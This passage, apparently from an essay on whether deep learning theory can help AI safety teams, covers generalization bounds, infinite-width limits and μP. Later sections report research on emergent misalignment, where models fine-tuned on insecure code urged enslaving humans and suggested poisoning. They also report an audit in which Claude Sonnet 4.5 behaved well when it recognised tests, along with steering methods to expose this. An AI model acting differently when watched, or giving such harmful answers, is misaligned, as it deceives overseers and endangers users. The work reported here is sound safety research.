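The norms measure how much each layer can amplify its input, and the distance is how far training moved the weights, relative to their size. The margin $\gamma$ is how much higher the network scores the right class than the next best one, and $m$ is the number of training examples.

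Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change as the number of training examples, $m$, grows. They trained five-layer networks, each layer 1,024 units wide, on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the networks made 2.7 times fewer errors, but the bounds became about 4.8 times larger, which would have led anyone relying on them to decide against collecting more data. The bounds grew because the norms in the numerator grew faster than the $\sqrt{m}$ in the denominator.

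The bounds improved when the networks trained on larger batches, so the exponents are not universal. But choosing a more favorable margin did not fix the bounds. In an explainer for Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, the two also report that the bounds were still rising after a sixteenfold increase in the size of the digit dataset.

They then proved that in some settings no bound of this general type can work. All the bounds so far rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter's first example is a linear classifier, the simplest kind there is. Each input has a short signal part, which reveals its class $y$ (either +1 or −1), and a noise part $z$ made of $D$ random numbers, where $D$ is much larger than $m$. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights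 for the noise part are then

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i z_i$$

so the classifier has stored the noise of every training example. It is right about an input when $y$ times its output is positive. With the constants Nagarajan and Kolter chose, this score is typically as follows:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
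| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

New noise is almost unrelated to the stored noise, so the signal determines the classification. If $D$ is 1,000 times $m$, the noise adds or subtracts about 1, and the classifier gets only about one new input in 25,000 wrong. But flipping the sign of all the noise in the training set makes the classifier get every example wrong.

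The reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original, because reversing the noise does not change its probability. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, say 5%, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. At most another 5% have their reversed versions among those excluded, so the bound must cover at least 90% of datasets along with their reversed versions. In some of these pairs, a classifier with almost no true error gets every example wrong on one of the datasets, so the bound must be close to 1. Removing bad classifiers from the class does not help, because the argument still works when every remaining classifier came from training and generalizes well.

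The second example is a neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on $m$ points, with $m$ between 4,000 and 65,000. The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all the moved points wrong at every training set size. Its boundary between the classes ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point, far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. New points almost never land in these bulges. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks typically have boundaries like this, simple on a large scale and complicated on a tiny one.

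Their proof has a gap, which they acknowledge. In both examples, the classifier does worse on the bad dataset than on new data, which is the harmless direction. So the proof doesn't rule out a one-sided bound, which limits only how much worse a network does on new data. But the standard tools all give two-sided bounds, including PAC-Bayes methods, which theorists usually present as one-sided. The proof also doesn't settle what happens when developers use explicit regularization.

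### Bounds for language models

The best reply to this comes from work on compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) replaces $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ in the finite-class bound with $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P(h)$ is a weight that the theorist assigns to each function $h$ before seeing the data. Equal weights recover the original bound. If functions with short descriptions get more weight, this term depends only on the network's compressed size, and $b$ in the shortcut becomes the number of compressed bits per example. The random-label experiment poses no problem for such a bound, because a network that has memorized random labels cannot be compressed much.

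The researchers treated each document in the training text as one example, which left so few examples that they had to compress the model very hard. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, allowing only a small set of adjustments to its random starting weights. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, limiting its error in guessing the next token to 96.41%, against 99.99% for random guessing. To prove this bound, they had to study a model that nobody would use. It often wrote ungrammatically and needed 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary GPT-2, which got no guarantee.

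A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, largely removed that objection. Using a result about sequences in which each item may depend on the ones before it, they counted tokens instead of documents, which gave them 1.2 trillion examples. They could then apply their bound to Meta's released LLaMA2 models, rounded to about two bits per parameter, without any special training. The rounded 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per token, which adds about 20 percentage points to its training error in the bound. The resulting bound on next-token error was 58.26%, compared with 47.50% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Zakerinia and co-authors' bound for groups of related models also increases with compressed size.

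These guarantees apply to models that people used, and they show that bounds for large networks don't have to be vacuous. The simplification is now in what the bounds cover. The 2024 bound averages over the contexts in the sampled text and covers what happens if the next token after each one is drawn again, but it doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounded quantity still tells us something about generalization, because many different tokens can follow most contexts. In GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The researchers also found an application that exactly fits the restriction to known contexts. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and ask a model which changes to make, so the contexts come from the training data.

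Safety teams, by contrast, worry most about contexts that the training data did not contain. The bounds also rank models in an unhelpful order. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 has a better bound than the 70-billion-parameter one, because the larger model's lower training error does not make up for its size. The chat versions, which Meta had fine-tuned for dialogue, have worse bounds than the base versions because this alignment training made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

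Safety teams are therefore unlikely to rely on these bounds. The main evidence on alignment for Claude Mythos Preview includes none of them. A team may have tried them privately, but even a tight bound on average error would reveal little about rare and dangerous behavior.

### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

The second example starts with a network that has one hidden layer of $N$ units. Theorists have scaled its output in two ways:

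$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

The weights $w_i$ determine which feature of the input the $i$-th unit responds to, $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $a_i$ is the unit's weight in the output. All the weights start at random values of about 1.

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Gradient descent moves every unit in a direction that helps, so the changes add up instead of canceling. If each weight moves by $s$, the output changes by about $\sqrt{N}s$ under the first scaling and by about $s$ under the second. Each weight therefore has to move by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ under the first scaling, or 0.01 when $N = 10{,}000$, and by about 1 under the second. This means the network can fit the data under the first scaling while each unit still responds to almost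 exactly the random feature it started with, whereas under the second the units have to change what they respond to.

Theorists call the first regime "lazy" and the second "rich". The lazy one is attractive because it can be solved. When the weights hardly move, the network is almost exactly linear in them:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

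Training then amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features, one per parameter. The similarity between two inputs is the dot product of their gradients, called the neural tangent kernel. Theorists can use the kernel and the data to calculate how well such a network will generalize. Simon and colleagues say this theory accurately predicts test error for linearized networks and reproduces double descent.

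But a network that cannot learn features usually needs more data than a real one, so the theory tends to be too pessimistic. It also cannot represent some things at all. One commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, who works on such limits, reports that the rich version learns the same algorithm for modular addition as real networks do, while the lazy version does not.

The difference also appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and co-authors, who trained a network of 200 units to imitate a smaller one with three. Whether the network learned any features depended on the constant that multiplied its output. When the constant was 0.1, the 200 units grew and lined up with the three features they were meant to learn. When it was 30, the loss still fell but the units barely moved.

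The contrast between $1/\sqrt{N}$ and 1 holds for a single hidden layer but does not carry over directly to deeper networks. Between two hidden layers, each unit sums $N$ inputs through weights that start at about $1/\sqrt{N}$. If training changes each of these weights by $1/N$ in a coordinated way, the changes add up to 1, and the unit has learned a new feature. With $N = 10{,}000$, weights of about 0.01 change by only 0.0001, yet the features change completely. In the lazy regime, the same weights change by about 0.000001, and the features shift by 0.01. In general, the regimes differ in how far the features move, so small changes to individual weights do not prove that a network is lazy.

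### From the rich limit to a rule for learning rates

For several years theorists could analyze the rich limit only for networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to networks of any depth in 2021. By Simon and colleagues' account, they wrote each training setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example

$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{\,c}$$

and asked which exponents keep training stable and nontrivial as the width goes to infinity. All the acceptable choices lead to one of two kinds of limit, one in which the features stay fixed and one in which they evolve. The maximal update parameterization, usually written μP, is the choice that lets the features evolve in every layer.

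The exponents matter to engineers because the best learning rate normally changes with the size of the model. For example, the optimizer Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of the gradient. In a hidden layer of width $N$, coordinated changes of $\eta$ shift each unit by about $N\eta$. If the width doubles and $\eta$ stays the same, each unit shifts twice as far per step, and training may become unstable. The learning rate for these layers should therefore shrink as $1/N$. If 0.01 works best at width 256, the rate at width 8,192 should be about 0.0003.

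Theory determines the exponents, so a developer only needs to tune $\eta_0$ and can do that on a small model. Yang and co-authors tested this in 2022 on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. As the models got wider, the best learning rate fell with standard settings but stayed nearly constant with μP.

The theory does not fully explain why tuning on a small model works as well as it does. It describes networks as their width goes to infinity, but a real model's width is much smaller than its dataset, and such tuning helps only if the best settings stop changing at modest widths. Simon and colleagues cite later studies suggesting that a few properties of the weight matrices stabilize at modest widths and largely determine those settings. Depth is less well understood. Theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root, and the two choices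 produce different networks in the infinite-depth limit. Simon and colleagues think it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

### The dispute over its usefulness

μP is the main exhibit for people who think that idealized theory can be useful. To the objection that theorists understand only primitive networks, Simon and colleagues reply that building up to large language models will indeed take a long time, but that "local theories" of small pieces can help sooner. Nothing on their list of practical successes required a theory of the whole model.

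In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan accepted μP as the notable exception to a poor record but gave the theory little credit for it. Chan argued that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or worked them out from a simple toy model, as Yang does in one of the papers in the series. This was consistent with the engineers' report that academic theory had not helped them with language models.

Chan partly retracted this a few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought that the lazy limit was typical of infinite-width theory and that μP was one brilliant person's achievement. On rereading the literature, Chan found that Yang had built on earlier Google Brain studies of how signals travel through wide random networks. μP therefore came out of a research tradition that had accumulated results and made predictions that later proved correct.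 Chan now recommends this work to mathematically minded newcomers.

The retraction is narrower than its title suggests. Chan does not withdraw the engineers' report, and still considers the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older bounds. Chan also thinks the infinite-width work does not solve the puzzles those results raised. Chan agreed with a commenter that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any understanding relevant to safety, but had used it in the argument as proof that theory can produce something people use.

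The engineers' report is compatible with the success of μP. A laboratory can measure how its best learning rate changes across a few model sizes and extrapolate, in which case its engineers would not need the derivation. Engineers may also use a rule that came from theory without thinking of it as theory. Chan's informal conversations are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Chan and the commenter who works on infinite-width limits also argued over an analogy with physics. The commenter asked readers to imagine physicists before the Second World War trying to work out whether the sun will destroy the earth. They would have studied idealized bodies, the hydrogen atom and a few limits. None of these describes the sun, but physicists eventually combined such pieces into a theory that does. Chan replied that physicists of the 1930s already knew what the sun is made of and roughly where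 its energy comes from, and that deep learning theory has nothing comparable. Chan saw a closer parallel in Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was only some 20 million years old. Kelvin did not know about nuclear energy, and more work with the physics of his time would not have corrected his answer.

Kelvin's case suggests judging a theory by whether it keeps the quantity being studied, rather than by how realistic it is. The finite-class bound is true of any network that stores its parameters in 16 bits, but it is useless because it ignores which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and generalization depends on that. Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, yet the theory of such networks produced a working rule. That rule depends on how far the features move in each training step, which the rich limit preserves. A theorist who wants to help a safety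 team can therefore start from an unrealistic network, as long as the simplification keeps whatever the team is asking about.

By this test, even the lazy limit may be worth reconsidering. It poorly describes how a language model learns from scratch, but fine-tuning starts from a model that already has good features and may need to change them only a little. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, where much of alignment training happens, is close to linear in a language model's parameters. The method they mention for tracing a model's outputs to its training data also relies on the neural tangent kernel, which comes from the lazy limit. The most useful result for alignment on their list therefore comes from a limit that theorists had abandoned as unrealistic.

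## The view that theory explains only what is already known

A theory can be useful even if it arrives after the facts it explains. General relativity, published in 1915, accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. It also predicted how far starlight bends as it passes the sun, a prediction that could have failed when astronomers tested it during an eclipse in 1919. A post hoc explanation accounts for a known result that it did not predict, but makes no new prediction that could fail. More time would not help a safety team, because such an explanation would give the team nothing to do differently.

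Some deep learning theory explains results that were already known but also makes predictions that can be tested on new cases. Cohen and colleagues' equations for the average path of training came years after the experiments they explain, but anyone can apply them to a new network and check whether the real path matches. Critics say that most deep learning theory doesn't make such predictions.

### The charge against theory

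The AI researcher Ege Erdil made this complaint in a comment on Hoogland's *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023). Erdil was waiting for "concrete out-of-sample predictions" and thought theorists had so far produced "mostly ex-post rationalizations", which are easy to come up with informally. Another commenter called the ability to predict non-trivial properties of real networks the "gold standard" and doubted that singular learning theory, the approach Hoogland favored, had met it. Hoogland instead criticized theorists for chasing bounds and urged them to explain observed phenomena such as double descent, though by Erdil's standard that advice could lead to more rationalizations.

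Three years later, Chan argued in *Quick Paper Review* that learning mechanics had mainly been used to produce more learning mechanics that "retrodict known empirical phenomena", that is, derive results people already have. Chan made an exception for the maximal update parameterization.

Scaling laws are a good example of the problem, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. The test loss of a language model falls roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11% if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and by 21% if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Theorists have attributed the power law to the dimension of the data, to superposition and to power laws hidden in the tasks themselves. Simon and colleagues consider predicting $\alpha$ from the dataset and the architecture the decisive test, but no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings.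 A laboratory that wants to know $\alpha$ therefore still has to train some small models and measure it.

### Three popular puzzles

Solving some of the best-known puzzles in the field may not matter much to practitioners. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) examine three "edge cases", surprising findings that hardly ever appear in practical applications. The papers that introduced these findings had a combined 7,272 citations by June 2025. At three major conferences in 2024, 389 accepted papers mentioned at least one of these findings.

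Experiments show that a network's error on new data can fall, rise and fall again as its number of parameters grows, a pattern called double descent. The pattern is not expected with suitable regularization, which includes stopping training early, and studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't show it. Double descent may therefore be rare in applications partly because engineers were already using regularization.

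Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data perfectly and generalizing to new data. Researchers mostly see it on small algorithmic datasets, and it weakens as the dataset grows. Attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed, and researchers who produced it on other kinds of data did so by starting the network with much larger weights than usual. The change also looks less abrupt in plots of loss than in plots of accuracy.

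The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained alone. Evidence suggests that the phenomenon is real and widespread. But the original method found the small network only after training the large one, by removing the least useful connections and resetting the rest to their starting weights, so it saved no computation during training. Jonathan Frankle, who co-proposed the hypothesis, said in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets".

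Jeffares and van der Schaar use a parody to show how easily one can explain such things after the fact. They round a network's parameters, count the prime numbers among them, and find that the count tracks test performance in both double descent and grokking. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small weights has few primes. Weights grow late in training, just when grokking happens, and in the double descent experiment the number of parameters grows too. The correlation is real, but a developer could not improve a model by controlling its primes.

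A useful theory has to apply to networks that nobody has trained yet, so accurately predicting one network's behavior isn't enough. The full list of a network's calculations and updates predicts its behavior perfectly, but it provides no general principle.

### A surprise about misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a fairer test for safety because it concerns behavior that safety teams want to prevent. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and co-authors reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that was not labeled as insecure (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions and 5.9% of a larger set. It said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze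 to someone tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and appeared in GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked it for code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not become misaligned. The intent behind the code therefore seemed to matter.

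The team came to this finding through research on whether models can describe their own behavior, not through a theory. They had found that a model fine-tuned on risky choices called itself "bold". When a model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, they began asking it harmless questions to check whether the rating was accurate.

Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to a post by Evans quoted in Boing Boing (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* records that when people online called the result obvious, Evans pointed them to the survey. The survey measured expectations and did not test a theory, but it makes it harder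 to claim in hindsight that the finding was obvious.

### Explanations and their predictions

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known explanation, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that grew out of toy models of superposition, to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, added each in turn to the original model's activity (a technique called steering), and kept the ten that produced misalignment most strongly. One of these responds to quotations from morally dubious characters.

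OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering the original model toward this feature made it misaligned. That is weak evidence, because OpenAI's researchers had chosen the feature for having this effect. Steering fine-tuned models away from the feature was a better test, and it reduced their misalignment. The reduction was nearly complete in models trained on insecure code, but not in those trained on bad legal advice.

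Wang and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a model told to write bad answers might leave traces of wider malice in its text, which another model could then copy during fine-tuning. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score, so there is much less to copy. Misalignment still emerged, which supports the idea that the model already had a malicious character to draw on.

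If that character came mainly from stories about evil AI, changing those stories should help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a test of this on four models with different pretraining text about AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, even those that had been better behaved beforehand. This counts against the narrow explanation based on stories about evil AI. It is still consistent with OpenAI's version, because novels and war reports contain plenty of villains who are not AIs.

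Another account led to a prediction that failed. Soligo and co-authors found in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction. If that direction were general, removing one model's direction from another should make the other safer. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) on a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

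Li and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity $h(x)$ on each test prompt $x$, and the average activity $\mu$ over the prompts in the fine-tuning data. They then calculated the distance

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h(x), \mu)$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil answers.

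They used the same measure to test the persona account. If fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character, its answers should follow the same pattern as those of a model told to play one. The table gives the correlations for four models whose fine-tuned versions were trained on insecure code.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
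| Fine-tuning | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 |

Only fine-tuning gives a strong negative correlation in every model, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. This conclusion is slightly too strong. Telling Olmo to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning it. A persona could also be active to different degrees on different prompts, which would fit both this result and OpenAI's steering experiments.

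The distance account did pass a further test. Three of the four harmful datasets contained requests for advice, like many of the test questions, and the fourth contained code. When Li and colleagues compared the same content in both formats, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in the code format. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterward.

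This comes closer to an advance prediction than any of the other explanations, but it predicts less than it seems to. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which hides much of the variation between single prompts, and they reported results from the network layer with the best correlation. Distance also failed to predict how evilness changed when they reworded a question or added random characters to it. More seriously, the main version of the measure uses only the prompts in the training data, not the answers. Good and bad medical advice in response to the same questions would therefore give identical distances, though only the bad advice makes a model misaligned. The measure can help a team guess where misalignment will appear if it appears at all, but not whether a dataset is dangerous.

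None of these accounts is a mathematical theory of training. The closest is a 2026 argument about inductive bias by Soligo and co-authors, who claim that training finds broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules, looking for a solution that fit the narrow task equally well but was better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This result is consistent with the argument, but a failed search over a few schedules cannot establish it.

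Some of the findings that a theory would need to explain are also unstable. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments, but that recovery depended largely on the length of the training answers. A theorist who had explained it as a deep property of networks would have been explaining an artifact, though OpenAI's result may have had a different cause. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the broad spread of misalignment as an open question, and noted that researchers can't test the explanations against one another because training setups differ.

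Meanwhile, a remedy appeared that doesn't require explaining emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A team can apply this by testing alignment at several points during fine-tuning.

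### What explanations are still good for

Defenders of theory have a stronger case than Erdil's comment suggests. Some theory predicted results before they were observed, as with the maximal update parameterization. An explanation can also help researchers decide where to look next before it predicts anything precisely. After the OpenAI researchers found features that became more active in misaligned models, they examined those that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of these could realign the models, though many caused little misalignment when suppressed. The first explanation was incomplete, but it led to an experiment that improved it. Wang and colleagues also found that their persona feature sometimes revealed a harmful training procedure before the model's sampled answers did. A team could monitor such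 a feature, although this would detect misalignment only after training has begun, rather than predict it from the data.

Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves defend research on odd phenomena, provided that it refines general theories. Double descent challenged the old rule that once a growing model starts to do worse on new data, making it larger won't help. Work on grokking exposed a numerical flaw in the softmax function, a standard component of networks, and led to a more stable version. The lottery ticket hypothesis, that a small share of a network's weights accounts for most of its performance, influenced methods for compressing and fine-tuning models. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which research will be useful by arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

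Most of these benefits went to people who build models, but one finding related to grokking bears on safety testing. Researchers who extended the idea found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of input can keep improving after ordinary test scores level off. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, behavior outside the task also changed late, but for the worse. Together, these results give a safety team reason not to rely on tests it ran when the task score stopped improving, although neither result shows how much later to test.

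### What a useful prediction would look like

A useful prediction would start from the model, the proposed data and the training settings, all of which a team has before fine-tuning. It would give a rate of misaligned answers on specified kinds of prompt, with a margin of error, and researchers would record it before the run. It would have to distinguish training data with bad advice from data with good advice on the same questions, and work on datasets unlike those used to develop it. It would also have to predict better than a trial run on a small model with the same data, which takes little compute but may mislead if larger models are more vulnerable.

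Even a partial prediction could save a lot of testing. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 overall, but to 1 in 50 of a certain kind. If a team samples 200 answers across all prompts, it has an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous one. If a theory predicts the risky kind beforehand and the team samples all 200 answers there, the chance is 98%. If the theory is wrong, the team finds nothing there and might wrongly conclude that the model is safe. It would therefore still need to test some prompts predicted to be harmless.

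## The view that theorists and safety teams are rewarded for different work

A forecast of how fine-tuning will change a model's behavior would be useful, but it is nobody's job to produce one. A theorist who spent two years on it might end up with a rough formula rather than a theorem, and with results that hold for only one company's training method. That would be hard to publish as theory. A safety team could use the forecast, but it may have only weeks before the model's release, which is too little time to develop one. On this view, little theory reaches practice because neither group is rewarded much for turning it into something safety teams can use.

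### What reviewers reward

Academic theorists need conference papers to get jobs and grants, so reviewers' tastes shape what they work on. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) recount that an experienced postdoc said early in Lipton's PhD that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc wasn't defending the system, but explained that even hard-to-follow equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's depth.

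One result is what Lipton and Steinhardt call "spurious theorems", which lend authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claims. They give one example from Steinhardt's own work and another from the paper that introduced the optimizer Adam, which included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems. In a convex problem, training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam still became a standard tool because it trained networks well.

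Lipton and Steinhardt wrote these anecdotes for a workshop on debates in the field and disclaimed any attempt at balance. Eight years later, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Position* about a "complexity premium", by which reviewers take intricate theory more seriously than a simple test that isolates a mechanism. They may reject an idea because it lacks a strong theorem, even if the theorem would hold only under assumptions that limit its relevance. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that the resulting theorems rarely predict anything observable in real models, so experiments cannot refute them.

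Diaz-Rodriguez doesn't count reviews or rejections either, but people who have done well under the system agree. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conferences tend "to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity". They also say theorists feel pressure in the other direction, to tack some engineering benefit onto a scientific paper, which usually weakens the science "without really affecting practice".

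These rewards favor problems that researchers can finish. Whether gradient descent converges on a deep linear network is a precise question, and a good student might prove an answer within a year. A student working on models' honesty could spend the same year looking for the right definitions and have no theorem to submit. Jeffares and van der Schaar documented that theorists have given attention to puzzles of little practical importance, as one would expect from such rewards.

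The closest thing to a measurement comes from explainability research, which develops methods for explaining a model's outputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and roughly 20% emphasized theory, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. On closer inspection, the theory typically dealt with side issues. The percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on only 22 of the 25 they checked.

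### What a release date rewards

Safety teams have to deliver something that works on the model their company is about to release. An edited system prompt was enough to address most of Claude Mythos 5's weaknesses in child safety. A theory of how training had caused those weaknesses could have helped with later models, but the release did not depend on it.

An audit of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows what such a team values in a method. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic therefore tried to suppress this recognition. They recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and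 on a contrasting prompt about talking to a real user, and then subtracted the difference while the model worked on the alignment tests:

$$h' = h - c\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at some point in the network, and $c$ sets the strength of the change. With this adjustment, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. More elaborate tools did no better than this single pair of prompts.

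If the subtracted difference also contained concepts related to misbehavior, the adjustment could have caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt this happened but think it is important to check. A theorist might want to know when, in general, such a subtraction removes only one concept, whereas the auditors needed evidence about one model before its release.

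### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The same priorities have changed mechanistic interpretability, a field that theorists hoped to serve. Simon and colleagues note that it has split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from the ambitious camp to the pragmatic one. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would judge its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

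The team gives several reasons. Models now display behavior, such as recognizing tests, that researchers could previously only speculate about. Most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Progress toward full explanation had also been disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately from interpretable parts. It learned little in the first six months about whether the autoencoders were useful, and much more once it tried them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these parts would handle unfamiliar inputs better, but they mostly did not.

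Critics of theory describe much the same failure, in which researchers improve a number that their colleagues recognize, without knowing what the improvement is useful for. This can evidently happen inside a company too, so academic reviewers are not the only cause.

The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would be useful in two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon. Researchers who explore out of curiosity aim to look for a proxy task after two weeks. If they don't have one, the team recommends at most one fixed-length extension. The general explanation of the edge of stability took 18 months to appear, so a theorist working under this rule would have had to show some use for it long before it was complete. But the team allows longer periods for research with slower feedback, and researchers may return to the same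 problem with a new approach.

Simon and colleagues also expect their open problems to take roughly ten years, so the two groups' time horizons overlap. They differ more over what counts as progress along the way. Theorists usually start with toy models. The DeepMind team considers these so far from current systems that projects on them need an unusually convincing link to safety. Simon and colleagues offer to help test the assumptions of interpretability, but the pragmatic camp has less need for that help. An auditor who gets a useful result by subtracting a direction can continue without knowing whether the direction corresponds to a concept.

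Google DeepMind denies that the team changed course to prove itself useful to Google. It says the team has considerable autonomy, and that people outside the AI companies, including Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach. This is the team's own account, but the outside support counts against the simplest version of the incentive view, that employers dictate what safety researchers study. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years has a reason to prefer quick results, regardless of their employer.

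In a comment on the forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic of this preference argued that it steers people away from important science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the pragmatic approach "quietly broken", but grants that slow research with no promised payoff is "a hard sell when safety pressure is high and timelines are short".

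Nanda's team concedes that some part of the field should do basic science, though its members disagree about how much. But they think curiosity-driven work is already more common than its value warrants, because many researchers enjoy it most. They admit it is hard to tell how crowded the ambitious work is.

### Data and people that stay inside companies

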